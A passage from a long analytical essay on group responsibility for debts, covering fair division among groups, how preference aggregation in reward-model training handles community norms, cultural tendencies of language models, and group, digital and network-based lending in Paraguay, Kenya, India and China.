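No division of these three assets satisfies all ten women, even up to one good. In any division, one of the groups receives at most one asset, and that group includes a member who has no use for that asset and wants both of the others.

A division that satisfies everyone up to one good is easier to guarantee when the groups are small. In *Almost Envy-Freeness in Group Resource Allocation*, Kyropoulou, Suksompong and Voudouris (2019) studied two groups whose members either want a good or don't, and value all the goods they want equally. They showed that such a division always exists for groups of five and one, or three and two, but may not exist for groups of six and one, four and two, or three and three. The counterexample for six and one has four goods. Each of the six wants a different pair, and the person on her own wants all four. She needs at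 least two, which leaves the six with at most two, so at least one of them gets neither of the goods she wants.

In *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups*, Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2025) studied divisions in which nobody would prefer another couple's share to their own couple's after some single good is removed from the other share. They proved that two couples can always find such a division but three or more sometimes can't, if people can attach any value to each good and value a share at the sum of its goods. Failures may be rare in practice. The researchers took 254 real problems submitted to Spliddit, a fair-division website, paired up the participants in more than 13,000 ways, and found that such a division existed every time. But these people had applied as individuals, and real couples might disagree in other ways.

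For large numbers of couples, the worst case gets worse. Dupré la Tour (2026), in *Bad News for Couples*, proved that with *k* couples, where *k* is at least 4, we may have to ignore at least

(1/96)√(*k*/2 − 1)

goods before nobody envies anyone. In the hard cases, exactly one partner in each couple wants any given good. To keep both partners content, every couple's share must then contain about the same number of goods, in about the same mix of his and hers. Since each couple disagrees about different goods, the division has to balance all these mixes at once. The formula exceeds one good only above roughly 18,000 couples, so for a village the counterexample with three couples is more informative.

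These are worst cases, and a lender might care more about typical ones. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2017), in *Asymptotic Existence of Fair Divisions for Groups*, assume that each person's values are random and independent of everyone else's. With equal-sized groups, a division that leaves nobody with any envy is likely to exist if the goods outnumber the people by a logarithmic factor. With fewer goods than people, such a division usually is unlikely to exist. For two groups of five people dividing three goods, their bound puts the chance below 1 percent. But women who chose one another as partners may want similar things, which would improve the odds.

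The difficulty disappears if whoever divides the goods may also decide who belongs to which group. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods with Variable Groups* (Gölz, Igarashi and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any number of groups of any sizes, some assignment of people and goods satisfies everyone up to one good. In the example, Meera could change places with a woman in the second group who wants the mill. Reassigning people may suit members of a library or a gym, but it is a poor solution for borrowers who chose their partners and are liable for each other's debts.

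### Satisfying half of each group

When no division satisfies everyone, we can ask what share of each group's members a division can always satisfy. For two groups of any size, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2017) proved in *Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* that the answer is half, if members count as satisfied when removing one good from the other group's share would end any envy they have. The proof assumes only that nobody minds receiving an extra good.

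The procedure lines up the goods and adds them one at a time to a block, starting from the left. It stops as soon as at least half the members of one group would accept the block up to one good, and that group gets the block. The other group gets the remaining goods.

The other group is also satisfied. Let *g* be the last good we added to the block. Before we added it, more than half the members of the other group would have rejected the block even up to one good, because they preferred the remaining goods whichever one of them we ignored. Without *g*, those remaining goods are exactly what their group now receives. So these members prefer their own share to the block without *g*, which means they accept the division up to one good.

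In the example, if the mill comes first, we stop immediately, because four women in each group would accept it. One group gets the mill, which leaves out one of its members. If the cart comes first, we also stop immediately, because three women in each group would accept it. One group gets only the cart, which leaves out two. Both results meet the guarantee, so whoever chooses the order can decide how many women are left out, and which ones.

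No method can guarantee that more than half of each group's members get at least half the goods they want. Suppose there are a great many goods, and each of two groups has one member for every possible set of 10, who wants only the goods in that set. One group gets at most half of all the goods, and whether it gets each good that a typical member wants is much like a coin toss. About 62 percent of its members get at least five of their 10. If each member wants 100 goods instead, about 54 percent get at least 50, and the figure falls towards half as the sets grow. Ignoring two goods, or any other fixed number, does not change this limit.

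A weaker standard can satisfy more people. Suppose a member is content if her share is worth at least as much to her as her second-favourite good. When a share's value is the sum of the values of its goods, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong show how to satisfy at least 3/5 of the members of each of two groups, and that no method can guarantee more than 2/3. If a share worth at least as much as her fifth-favourite good is enough, they can satisfy about 94 percent of each group.

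One method lets two groups take turns picking a good, and each group chooses by a weighted vote. A member's vote doubles in weight each time the other group takes one of her favourites, and drops to zero once she has one of them. This gives some protection to members who keep losing. Another method, which satisfies half of each group, lacks this protection and puts no limit on how badly the other half can do.

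The guarantee shrinks as the number of groups grows. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong proved that, for *k* groups, some division satisfies at least 1/*k* of each group up to two goods, and that no larger fraction is possible in general. With ten groups, the guarantee covers only one in ten members of each group.

### Coalitions that object

The term "group envy-freeness" usually refers to a standard for division among individuals rather than groups. Each person has her own share, and any coalition of people may object if they could take the shares of an equally large coalition and divide them in a way they would prefer.

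Suppose one woman eats only maize and another eats only beans. Each has tools that are worth 10 to her. Two neighbours each have a sack of maize and a sack of beans. Each woman values a sack of the food she eats at 8, so neither envies either neighbour. As a pair, though, they have an objection that neither has alone, because if they had the neighbours' four sacks instead of their tools, one could take both sacks of maize and the other both sacks of beans, which would be worth 16 to each of them.

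The only thing these two women need to have in common is that they would gain from the same exchange. Meera's group, by contrast, exists before the division and uses its share jointly. *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2020) distinguishes fairness among families from this kind of group envy-freeness and from the statistical group fairness that AI researchers study.

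*For One and All* (2023) is a mixed case in which the groups are fixed but the goods go to individuals. Its definitions of a group's envy assume that all members value the goods alike, so they would not help with Meera's complaint, which arises because she and her partners disagree.

### Who speaks for the group

This branch of the theory resolves one doubt about making the group the moral unit, because it defines a group's claim mathematically without requiring the group to divide the mill among its members. But in each version, whether the group has a complaint depends on how its members value the shares. If the first group met, listened to Meera and decided by its own rules that the mill was a fair share, the decision would not change the result unless it changed what the members valued.

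Bade and Segal-Halevi come closest to letting a group apply its own standards. In their "aggregate" version, each family can combine its members' preferences in its own way. Suppose Meera's group judges a share by its least satisfied member. The mill is worth nothing to Meera, while the cart and pump are worth at least 40 to every member, so the group has a complaint. However, the combined ranking must match the members' preferences whenever they all agree, so it can't represent a savings club whose constitution forbids it to accept a gift that every member would like.

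The "collective" version treats one share as better for a family than another only if all its members agree. Neither group in the example would then have a complaint, because only four women in the first group prefer the mill and only one woman in the second has no use for it. A single contented member can therefore block the complaint of all the others, whereas under the unanimous version a single unhappy member makes a division unfair. The mathematics shows what each version makes possible, but not how much disagreement a group may override.

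Fair division takes each group's entitlement as an input, so the judgement about responsibility or desert has to come from somewhere else. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan's *Fair Cake-Cutting among Families* allows families to have unequal entitlements, for instance because one paid more towards a shared holiday flat. An arbitrator could set a group's entitlement at 40 percent instead of 50 because it paid less for the assets, or because the other group covered its debts last year. The calculation would be the same in either case.

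The definitions also leave out what members owe one another. If Meera covered a partner's instalments last year, she might feel that her group should have held out for the pump in return. The definitions would still give her objection the same weight as that of a newcomer who valued the three assets the same way.

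## Preference aggregation and collective judgements

Fair-division theory starts from how much each member of a group values a share. Developers who train language models on human feedback also start from individuals' choices, but they combine these into one score that applies to everyone who uses the model. That score can favour answers that make a group responsible for a member's debt, but representing a particular group's authority to decide the matter is much harder.

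### One reward from many choices

Suppose a member of a savings club asks an AI assistant what the club should do about a woman who has gambled away a bank loan. Annotators have compared possible answers in pairs, and a developer fits a reward *r*, a number for each answer, so that the numbers predict their choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is

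Pr(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If *y* scores one point more, it is 73 percent. To fit the rewards, the developer minimises the sum, over all recorded choices, of

log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected answer) − *r*(chosen answer))),

which is large when the rejected answer has the higher reward.

When annotators disagree, fitting a reward model to their comparisons settles the disagreement by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting rule, as Halpern and colleagues explain. The rule scores an answer by how often people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. If there are enough comparisons and each reward can be set freely, the fitted rewards put the answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. At the best fit, an answer's average predicted rate of winning must equal its actual rate,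 because otherwise the developer could improve the fit by raising or lowering its reward. A higher reward always means a higher predicted rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

Suppose 65 annotators rank leaving the debt to the woman first, lending her the money second, and paying the debt for her third. The other 35 rank lending first, paying second, and leaving the debt to her third.

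| Answer | Preferred to "leave it to her" | Preferred to "lend her the money" | Preferred to "pay it for her" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to her | – | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Lend her the money | 35% | – | 100% | 67.5% |
| Pay it for her | 35% | 0% | – | 17.5% |

"Lend her the money" gets the highest reward, although 65 of the 100 annotators would rather leave the debt to her. But many developers first replace the individual choices in each comparison with the majority's choice, a step that looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. "Leave it to her" wins both of its contests, so it now comes first and the assistant's advice changes.

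Adding a paraphrase can also change which answer ranks first. If the developer includes a second version of "lend her the money", annotators will split about evenly between the two versions, and each version's average falls to about 62 percent. "Leave it to her" stays at 65 percent and now ranks first under the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide which answers count as near-copies. In practice, one set of parameters also has to score every answer to every question, so the fitted reward can rank an answer above one that every annotator preferred to it.

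### Ranking whole outcomes

The best defence of this method is that it doesn't require annotators to think only about individuals. An annotator can rank "all five neighbours share the debt" above "only the woman who defaulted pays" because she believes that neighbours owe this to one another. Although she ranks as an individual, she can consider the whole outcome, including who pays, how the group decided and what its members think of one another afterwards. Critics of the method, such as Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) in *Full-Stack Alignment*, accept that preferences can technically include concern for other people, for norms and for roles.

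Annotators' choices can also help distinguish joint liability from solidarity, which payment records can't do when the same people pay the same amounts. A developer could ask annotators to choose between two answers about a neighbour who refuses to pay the extra 30, one stating that she breached her obligation and the other that she was unkind but within her rights. People who believe in joint liability would choose the first answer and people who believe in solidarity the second, though both groups would approve if she paid.

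The comparison is informative only if the answers differ in no other way, since annotators may simply prefer the longer or gentler one. The wording of the question can also influence them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Calling the money "her debt" or "the group's debt" could have a similar effect, so a developer would need to try both wordings.

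One choice per person also gives little information about the nature of a disagreement. If annotators split evenly, all of them might be indifferent, or half might feel strongly one way and half the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two choices per person are enough to tell these cases apart. Two communities with settled and opposite rules need a different response than a hundred people who don't mind either way.

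### Two communities, one reward

Suppose 100 annotators choose between leaving the debt to the woman and sharing it. Sixty come from an individualist community and 40 from a collectivist one, and in each community 90 percent hold the local view.

| Annotators | Choose "leave it to her" | Reward of "leave it to her" minus reward of "share it" |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist community | 54 of 60 | +2.2 |
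| Collectivist community | 4 of 40 | −2.2 |
| Both together | 58 of 100 | +0.32 |

If the developer pools the choices, "leave it to her" has the higher reward in every community, including the one where nine in ten people reject it.

Later training can turn this small lead into nearly uniform advice. In the standard method, the ideal trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to its earlier probability times exp(*βr*), where *β* sets how strongly the developer weights the reward *r*. If the two answers started out equally likely, the model recommends "leave it to her" 58 percent of the time when *β* is 1 and 83 percent when *β* is 5.

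A better voting rule doesn't help the smaller community. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that Halpern and colleagues describe, searches for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, rather than relying on a single reward. This is useful when majority preferences form a cycle, with *A* preferred to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. But if one answer beats all the others, as here, the basic method puts all the probability on that answer. A compromise such as lending the money might offend fewer people, but it may be neither community's rule. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that a single moderate answer can conceal several clusters of incompatible judgements.

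The developer can fix the immediate problem by fitting a separate reward for each community. "Leave it to her" then leads by 2.2 in one and trails by 2.2 in the other, so each community gets the answer that most of its annotators chose. This is one kind of pluralistic alignment, which covers methods that keep different views separate instead of averaging them. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers typically group annotators by demographics or by patterns in their answers, then fit one reward to each group. The model can show users several answers, follow the user's stated preference, or pick among the rewards at random. Random choice preserves the overall balance of opinion, but it would work poorly for advising a savings club, because one member might be told that the others owe the money and another, asking the same day, that they don't.

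With separate rewards, the four dissenters in the collectivist community are still outvoted, now by 36 to 4. Separate rewards also require identifying which community a user belongs to, and a woman who has moved from one to the other may belong to both. More importantly, a cluster may be only a statistical group of people who answer alike but have never met, with no way to decide anything together or excuse anyone. Even if the cluster is a real village, its reward reflects the villagers' separate choices rather than a joint decision.

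Two-level aggregation would come closer to a collective decision. Each village would first reach a verdict by its own procedure, and a lender that needed one rule for all of them would then combine the verdicts. The result can differ from a pooled vote. Suppose three villages have ten people each, and two favour "leave it to her" by 6 to 4 while the third unanimously favours "share it". "Leave it to her" wins by two villages to one but would lose a pooled vote by 18 to 12. Whoever draws the village boundaries, or decides how much each village counts, can therefore change the rule. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that people should settle such weights democratically too, for example through a council that takes expert advice.

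### Individualism in language models

Most users never tell a model what their community believes, so it matters what the model assumes and whether it adapts to the language of the question. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three models on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, using prompts that covered ten countries and seven languages. Two other language models rated the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the study compared these ratings with World Values Survey responses from each country.

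On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. The models were also slightly more deferential than one would expect from the survey when a user asked about challenging a manager.

These gaps depend on treating two different scales as one. The survey scores come from questions on subjects such as divorce, religion and obedience, which Jeripity Venkata rescaled to run from 1 to 5. A 3 on that scale may not mean the same as a 3 for a piece of advice. The survey scores also make Japan more individualist than the United States, at 4.07 against 3.52, so they may be a poor guide to how willing people are to answer for their relatives. Still, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found a similar default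 with a different questionnaire. Most of the eight models it tested came closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture, and seven moved closer to another culture when told to adopt it.

The evidence on language is less consistent. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reported in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* that GPT's answers put more weight on relationships and the group in Chinese than in English. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives an example from the study, in which GPT recommended a slogan for an insurance company. It leaned towards a slogan about the customer's family when using Chinese and one about the customer alone when using English.

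Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tried to replicate the study with eight models and more questions. Language had no overall effect on their measures of collectivism, although DeepSeek and Qwen scored somewhat higher in Chinese. The results may differ because the tests did: Sun and Wang had to write new questions, since the earlier team had not released its own, and they also made the models give reasons. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, when the country was already stated, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change.

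Changing the language can also change a model's verdicts without introducing local reasons. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had also judged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. One of the best models explained its verdicts mainly by consequences in every language except Hindi, where duty was more prominent, and its Chinese explanations showed no clear emphasis on harmony or the collective.

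The largest of these studies, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), uses more recent models and finds that the choice of model affects moral judgements more than the language does. It collected 1.1 million replies about short moral stories from eight models in six languages. A model's judgements correlated at 0.88 with its own judgements in another language, and at 0.81 with another model's judgements in the same language.

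Huang and colleagues also show how a researcher could mistake a grammatical difference for a moral one. After a negative question like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", "yes" can mean that it was wrong or that it wasn't, depending on the language and the speaker. When they interpreted "yes" by a fixed rule, their interpretation contradicted the rest of the reply 31 percent of the time after negative questions, compared with 3 percent after plain ones.

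None of these studies covers who should pay a neighbour's debt. But they suggest that models favour personal autonomy in family matters, which is some reason to expect "leave it to her" as the default answer. A club that wants the assistant to apply the club's rule would do better to state it than to rely on the model to infer it from the language of the question.

### When majorities contradict one another

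Even a clearly stated rule can leave a group unsure what it has decided. Suppose the club excuses a missed payment if the hardship was beyond the member's control *and* she warned the group in time. Three officers consider a case:

| Officer | Beyond her control? | Warned in time? | Excused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| Leela | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

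Each officer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts how List and Pettit generalised it into an impossibility theorem and so founded the theory of judgement aggregation. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent verdicts if it allows members to hold any consistent opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

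The club therefore has to choose a procedure, which is part of what it takes to be a group agent in List's sense. The woman is excused if the officers vote on the conditions and draw the conclusion from those votes, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion.

Voting on the conclusion respects the officers' overall judgements but leaves the club without a reason to give her, because most officers think the hardship was beyond her control and most think she warned them in time. If she has to explain herself to the club, she can fairly expect the club to explain its refusal. Voting on the conditions would supply reasons, but it can produce a verdict that nobody supports. Suppose there is a third condition, regular attendance, and each officer thinks she fails a different condition. Each condition passes two to one, so the club excuses her although all three officers would have refused.

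Pooled preferences don't record which procedure the club uses. If the officers act as annotators and compare "she is excused" with "she is not excused", the second answer wins two to one. If they instead compare answers about each condition, and the assistant draws the conclusion from the winning answers, it will excuse her. A developer who trains on all three questions could produce an assistant that tells her the hardship was beyond her control, that she gave enough warning, and that she is not excused. The officers could compare only complete and consistent sets of answers, but each of them has a different favourite, so the result would depend on their second choices and on the voting rule.

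The developer could also ask the officers which procedure they prefer, but their preference is not the club's rule. If a general meeting adopted voting on the conditions last year, the officers should follow that procedure until the club changes it, even if two of them now regret it.

### Reasons, roles and shared norms

The missing procedure is an example of a wider problem. Edelman and colleagues argue that a ranking records what people choose but not why, so a reasoned disagreement about free speech looks like a difference in taste. Similarly, two women in a borrowing group would have the same rankings if one covered her partner's debt because "she is one of us" and the other did so because she feared losing her next loan.

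People also make decisions as holders of a role or as members of a group. A treasurer may want to forgive a friend's debt and still believe that a treasurer must not. If the developer doesn't say whether she should answer as a treasurer or as a friend, either choice could be sincere. Some norms also determine what an action is. Edelman and colleagues give the example of bowing, which expresses respect because a community treats it that way. Similarly, handing over 30 may be a gift, a loan or payment of one's own debt, depending on a rule the neighbours share.

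These objections apply to the rankings more than to the answers that annotators rank. An answer can refer to a role, as in "as treasurer, you should refuse", and a reward model can learn to favour answers that respect roles. The rankings don't record whether annotators chose that answer for its stated reason, though a developer could ask them.

Edelman and colleagues also reject the common alternative of writing values as loose text, because the text doesn't settle how to apply it or separate a considered value from a political slogan. They propose "thick models of value", which have enough structure to distinguish values from cravings or slogans and to connect values with reasons. In one such method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay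 attention to when making the choice. Interviews like this might show that the club's officers care more about whether the woman was honest than about whether she paid. But Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Interviewing the officers separately would also capture their individual reasons better than it would capture the club's decision.

### Negotiated norms and collective constitutions

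Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also reject the preferentist outlook, propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate the standards it should follow. Borrowers, a savings club and a lender might agree, for example, that the lender's assistant will accept the club's decisions about excuses. Such an agreement can settle who has authority, which pooling separate choices can't do. But a woman who badly needs her next loan can't bargain hard, so the agreement may reflect the lender's power as much as anyone's idea of fairness.

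Another option is a constitution that members of the public write together, as in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment of 2023. Halpern and colleagues point out that writing such a constitution already involves aggregating preferences, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between its principles. Suppose 70 percent of people approve of "members should help one another" and 70 percent approve of "people should repay their own debts". At least 40 percent must approve of both, and neither principle settles what to do about the gambler. These texts can also be vague. Edelman and colleagues give the example of "The AI should be fun". A savings club has an advantage here because it also has officers to interpret its constitution and meetings to amend it.

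Bachmann and colleagues want collective decisions throughout development, including whether to build a system, what data to collect and what the system should aim for. They discuss "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate about AI, and a framework that ranks such schemes by how much control the public really has. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, favour letting communities customise AI systems and having many legitimate centres of oversight. They worry that a system with hidden ideas about the good life will become paternalistic. But a community that customises an assistant could be just as paternalistic towards its own members.

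Deliberation doesn't remove the risk to minorities either, especially if an AI system takes the minutes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research showing that language models' summaries systematically under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions. If the club's assistant summarised a meeting this way, it could easily omit a single member's objection.

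### A fixed floor

According to *Position*, a deeper problem with negotiation is that people with harmful values can use a fair procedure to endorse those values. The paper proposes that AI systems aim to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only where those limits allow.

This floor leaves plenty of room for group responsibility. *Position* treats individualism and collectivism as a legitimate trade-off, because no external standard shows that either is correct. It calls career advice incompetent if the advice assumes that a collectivist user holds individualist values. An assistant could therefore follow a club's rule that members share a debt, but it could not help the officers falsify the accounts.

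Critics may reply that the floor is a product of Western culture. *Position* accepts that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but argues that each part is judged against something other than popular preference: accuracy against reality, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, competence against outcomes, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably.

The argument is more convincing for accuracy than for competence, because judging competence requires someone to choose which outcomes count. *Position* would base that choice on the user's goal, but the woman in our example wants more time, the officers want the club to survive and the lender wants its money.

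The floor also permits some of what *Position* condemns. *Position* reports that parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate, honest and law-abiding assistant could help them do so, unless competence also covers what happens to the child. Similarly, a village can make a widow pay her brother-in-law's debts without deceiving anyone or breaking any law, so the floor protects her only as far as local law does.

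### How far preferences can represent a rule

Preference aggregation can represent a community's rule, because annotators can rank "split the shortfall among those who can pay" above every alternative. Pooling rankings from different communities may replace one community's rule with another's, but using a separate reward for each community can largely fix this.

It can also distinguish the rule from others with the same payments, provided the developer asks about cases where the rules differ, such as when a neighbour refuses to pay. Ordinary training data may include few such comparisons, but that is a shortage of data rather than a limit of the method. The claim that preference aggregation *cannot* represent group responsibility is therefore too strong for these two meanings of "responsibility".

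Preference rankings alone cannot give the club's decision authority. Annotators could rank "follow the club's decision" above every other answer, but the assistant would then defer only because enough annotators favoured it, and might stop if the next group disagreed. To make the decision binding, the developer would have to instruct the assistant to find out what the club decided, check that the club followed its own procedure, and apply the result. Preferences might help the developer decide whether to give that instruction, but after that the assistant would follow the club's decision, whether it excused the woman or refused to.

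## The unit that credit scoring and credit law use

A savings club may excuse a member's missed payment, but the next lender she approaches will probably never hear of it. The lender sees only what it records, and it already records a person, household, company or group as the borrower. Lenders and lawmakers choose that unit, and people then adjust their dealings with one another to fit it. For example, neighbours who answer for one another's debts may have learned to do so from a lender.

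### Women's committees in Paraguay

The anthropologist Caroline Schuster spent eighteen months with Fundación Paraguaya, a non-profit lender in the border city of Ciudad del Este. In *The Social Unit of Debt* (2014), she describes several ways of defining a borrower there: individual loans, loans to committees of women entrepreneurs, credit scores, and a short-lived programme of men's committees. She argues that lenders produce the well-connected women borrowers they want to lend to.

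Schuster's essay for the Society for Cultural Anthropology, *Your Family and Friends are Collateral*, describes how Fundación Paraguaya lent small sums, usually less than $100, to groups of 15 to 25 neighbours, who repaid together over three to four months. The lender ran a credit check on each woman and combined the results to judge the group. The women then had to meet, manage shared money and put pressure on anyone who fell behind. In Schuster's account, the borrowing itself created much of their social collateral, although lenders and their critics both tend to assume that poor women already have social ties to pledge.

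According to Schuster's summary of her fieldwork, some committees also raised money for their instalments through raffles, bake sales and parties, so part of it came from relatives and neighbours who had not signed for the loan. Even individual loans often made a relative or partner responsible. One borrower, Viki, ran a shop from her front room and sold most of her stock to neighbours on credit. Her repayments depended on theirs, and she was ashamed of having to chase them for payment. She eventually gave up the shop.

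The men's committees soon ended, but this is weak evidence that men have fewer ties to pledge. If committees help create women's ties, we can't treat those ties as a fixed difference between women and men that existed before the lending.

An ethnography of one lender can't measure how much the committees changed their members' relationships. The Kolkata experiment gives some independent evidence that lending groups can change relationships, because women whom loan officers had put together grew closer when they met more often. This complicates the premise that some communities assign responsibility to groups. A developer who interviewed Paraguayan borrowers after years of committee lending might hear that "we" owe the money and mistake the lender's rule for a local tradition. The borrowers may still have come to accept the rule as their own, even if they first followed it to get a loan.

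### Phone records in Nairobi

Digital lenders in Kenya mostly deal with individuals. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) examines how start-ups, banks and phone companies there decide whom to lend to. Mwesigwa lived in Nairobi from February to November 2025, observed four start-ups and interviewed 30 people, most of them in finance or data science.

Many applicants have little or no record at a credit bureau, so lenders use data from applicants' phones. Safaricom, which runs the dominant payment service M-Pesa, guards its data, but M-Pesa sends customers a text message after every transaction. Once an applicant gives a loan app permission, software can read those messages and reconstruct her account. People then have to interpret the messages. One annotation team received 50,000 messages to label, and its leader suggested adding "sports betting" and "food"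 to the categories. Lenders may also use credit-bureau files and data about the phone itself.

Before a lender has any repayment history, someone has to guess what makes a borrower risky. A consultant called this "guesswork, but expert guesswork". A start-up that Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot guessed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay, but the repayment rate was only about 20 percent. Moonshot said this was because such people borrow from five or six lenders and don't much mind a small penalty. It now adjusts the size of each loan to the borrower instead of only predicting whether she will default.

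Ties between people can count against them in these systems. Moonshot gives each phone an identifier and checks whether other people are borrowing with the same phone. A staff member gave the example of 20 applications in ten days from one phone, under four different numbers. That could well be fraud, but sharing a phone is also common in rural areas and among poorer city dwellers, whom these lenders say they want to include. If the five neighbours, who trust one another, shared a phone and each applied for her own loan, the lender might mistake them for one person committing fraud.

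Phone numbers can even link people who have never met. Telephone companies resell numbers after a period of disuse, and because of a flaw in the lender's records, the buyer of a defaulter's old number can be held responsible for the loan or listed as a defaulter at a credit bureau.

Personal ties still help people borrow from savings and credit cooperatives, especially those based in a church or community. Some borrowers blacklisted by the bureaus get loans there through directors or loan officers they know. An engineering manager who had worked for a telephone company blamed this practice for much of Kenya's bad debt. But the German cooperative in Leer also relied on personal knowledge when it gave a sick man more time. To tell favouritism from good judgement, we would need to know how well the blacklisted borrowers repaid.

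Even when every loan is individual, borrowers share losses. A bank manager told the researchers that 20 to 30 percent of new mass-market borrowers default, and that lenders have to use "the good customers to take care of the bad customers". Suppose a lender needs 108 back for every 100 it lends, and one borrower in five pays nothing. The other four must then pay 135 each, 27 more than if everyone paid. Under joint liability, the four neighbours each paid a similar amount extra, 30. But the digital lender's customers don't know whose debt they are covering, so they can't ask whether that borrower was ill.

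The Kenyan government's Hustler Fund, which has made small loans by phone since 2022, did not report defaulters to the credit bureaus. A human rights group put its default rate at 68.3 percent. But the fund also set out to reach people whom other lenders excluded, its scoring ignored gambling and account turnover, and some of the businesses involved saw it as a political promise. Any of these could explain the high default rate, so we can't infer from it how many people repay only to avoid a blacklisting.

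### Debt collection through a borrower's contacts

Some people in India turned to loan apps to keep their relatives and neighbours out of their affairs. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Wang and colleagues interviewed 29 app users with low or middle incomes, mainly in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. When one mother asked relatives for help with school fees, they told her to move her child to a free government school. Several interviewees felt that borrowing from people they knew meant pledging their self-respect. An app could send them money within minutes without their having to tell anyone else.

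Several apps also required access to the phone's contact list. If a borrower fell behind, predatory lenders used the list to guess, sometimes wrongly, who was close to her, and harassed those people too. They did this over debts as small as 2,000 rupees, about $27. In one case, a lender sent the borrower's photograph and details of the unpaid loan to her friends and relatives on WhatsApp. The borrower lost friends and a job, and attempted suicide.

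This kind of collection relies on social collateral, as group lending does. Unlike members of an ordinary borrowing group, who know that they are liable and receive loans in return, the people in a contact list have agreed to nothing and receive nothing. The borrower let the app read the list, often without reading the terms, but she couldn't consent for everyone in it. One interviewee compared sharing her data to pledging gold for a loan, but a contact list includes other people's data, which isn't the borrower's to pledge.

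The people who suffer from a default are in very different positions:

| Person affected by someone else's default | Did she agree to bear this? | What she may lose | Can she ask why the borrower defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner in a joint-liability group | Yes, if she accepted the group and its terms | Money and her next loan | Yes, and she may be able to give or withhold help |
| Reliable customer of a digital lender | She agreed to the price, but not to cover anyone in particular | The extra interest | No |
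| Buyer of a defaulter's old number | No | Access to credit | No, she doesn't know the borrower |
| Person in the borrower's contact list | No | Privacy, peace and perhaps a friendship | Yes, but the lender needn't accept the answer |

Feinberg's conditions for collective liability explain what is wrong in the last row. The contacts have no notice of the burden and little control over the borrower. Some may also have no solidarity with her, since a contact list can include a former employer or a plumber.

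The interviewees rarely blamed the lenders. Many were grateful for the money, thought that a loan created a duty to accept almost any terms, and blamed themselves when things went badly. Ramesh and colleagues argue that requiring companies to explain their algorithms will achieve little if borrowers feel too indebted to demand an explanation. We can't tell from their sample how common this attitude is, and several people took part because they wanted to thank loan companies. But the interviews do illustrate a one-sided form of accountability, in which only the borrower has to answer to anyone.

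### Scores that draw on a network

A lender can also use ties between companies before it makes a loan. In China, small companies that lack property to pledge often guarantee one another's bank loans, so one default can spread through a network of firms. *Risk Assessment for Networked-guarantee Loans Using High-order Graph Attention Representation* (Dawei Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a model built to predict such defaults. The model treats companies as points and guarantees as arrows between them. It learns a numerical description of each company from its place in the network, including its links to companies several steps away, and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It uses this description to predict whether the company will default.

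A simpler calculation shows why the network matters. Suppose a bakery has guaranteed a builder's loan. The bakery has a 4 percent chance of default if the builder repays, and a 50 percent chance if he defaults and it must pay his debt. If the builder has a 20 percent chance of default, the bakery's overall risk is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50, or 13.2 percent. If the builder loses his best customer and his risk doubles to 40 percent, the bakery's risk rises to 22.4 percent, although its own business has not changed.

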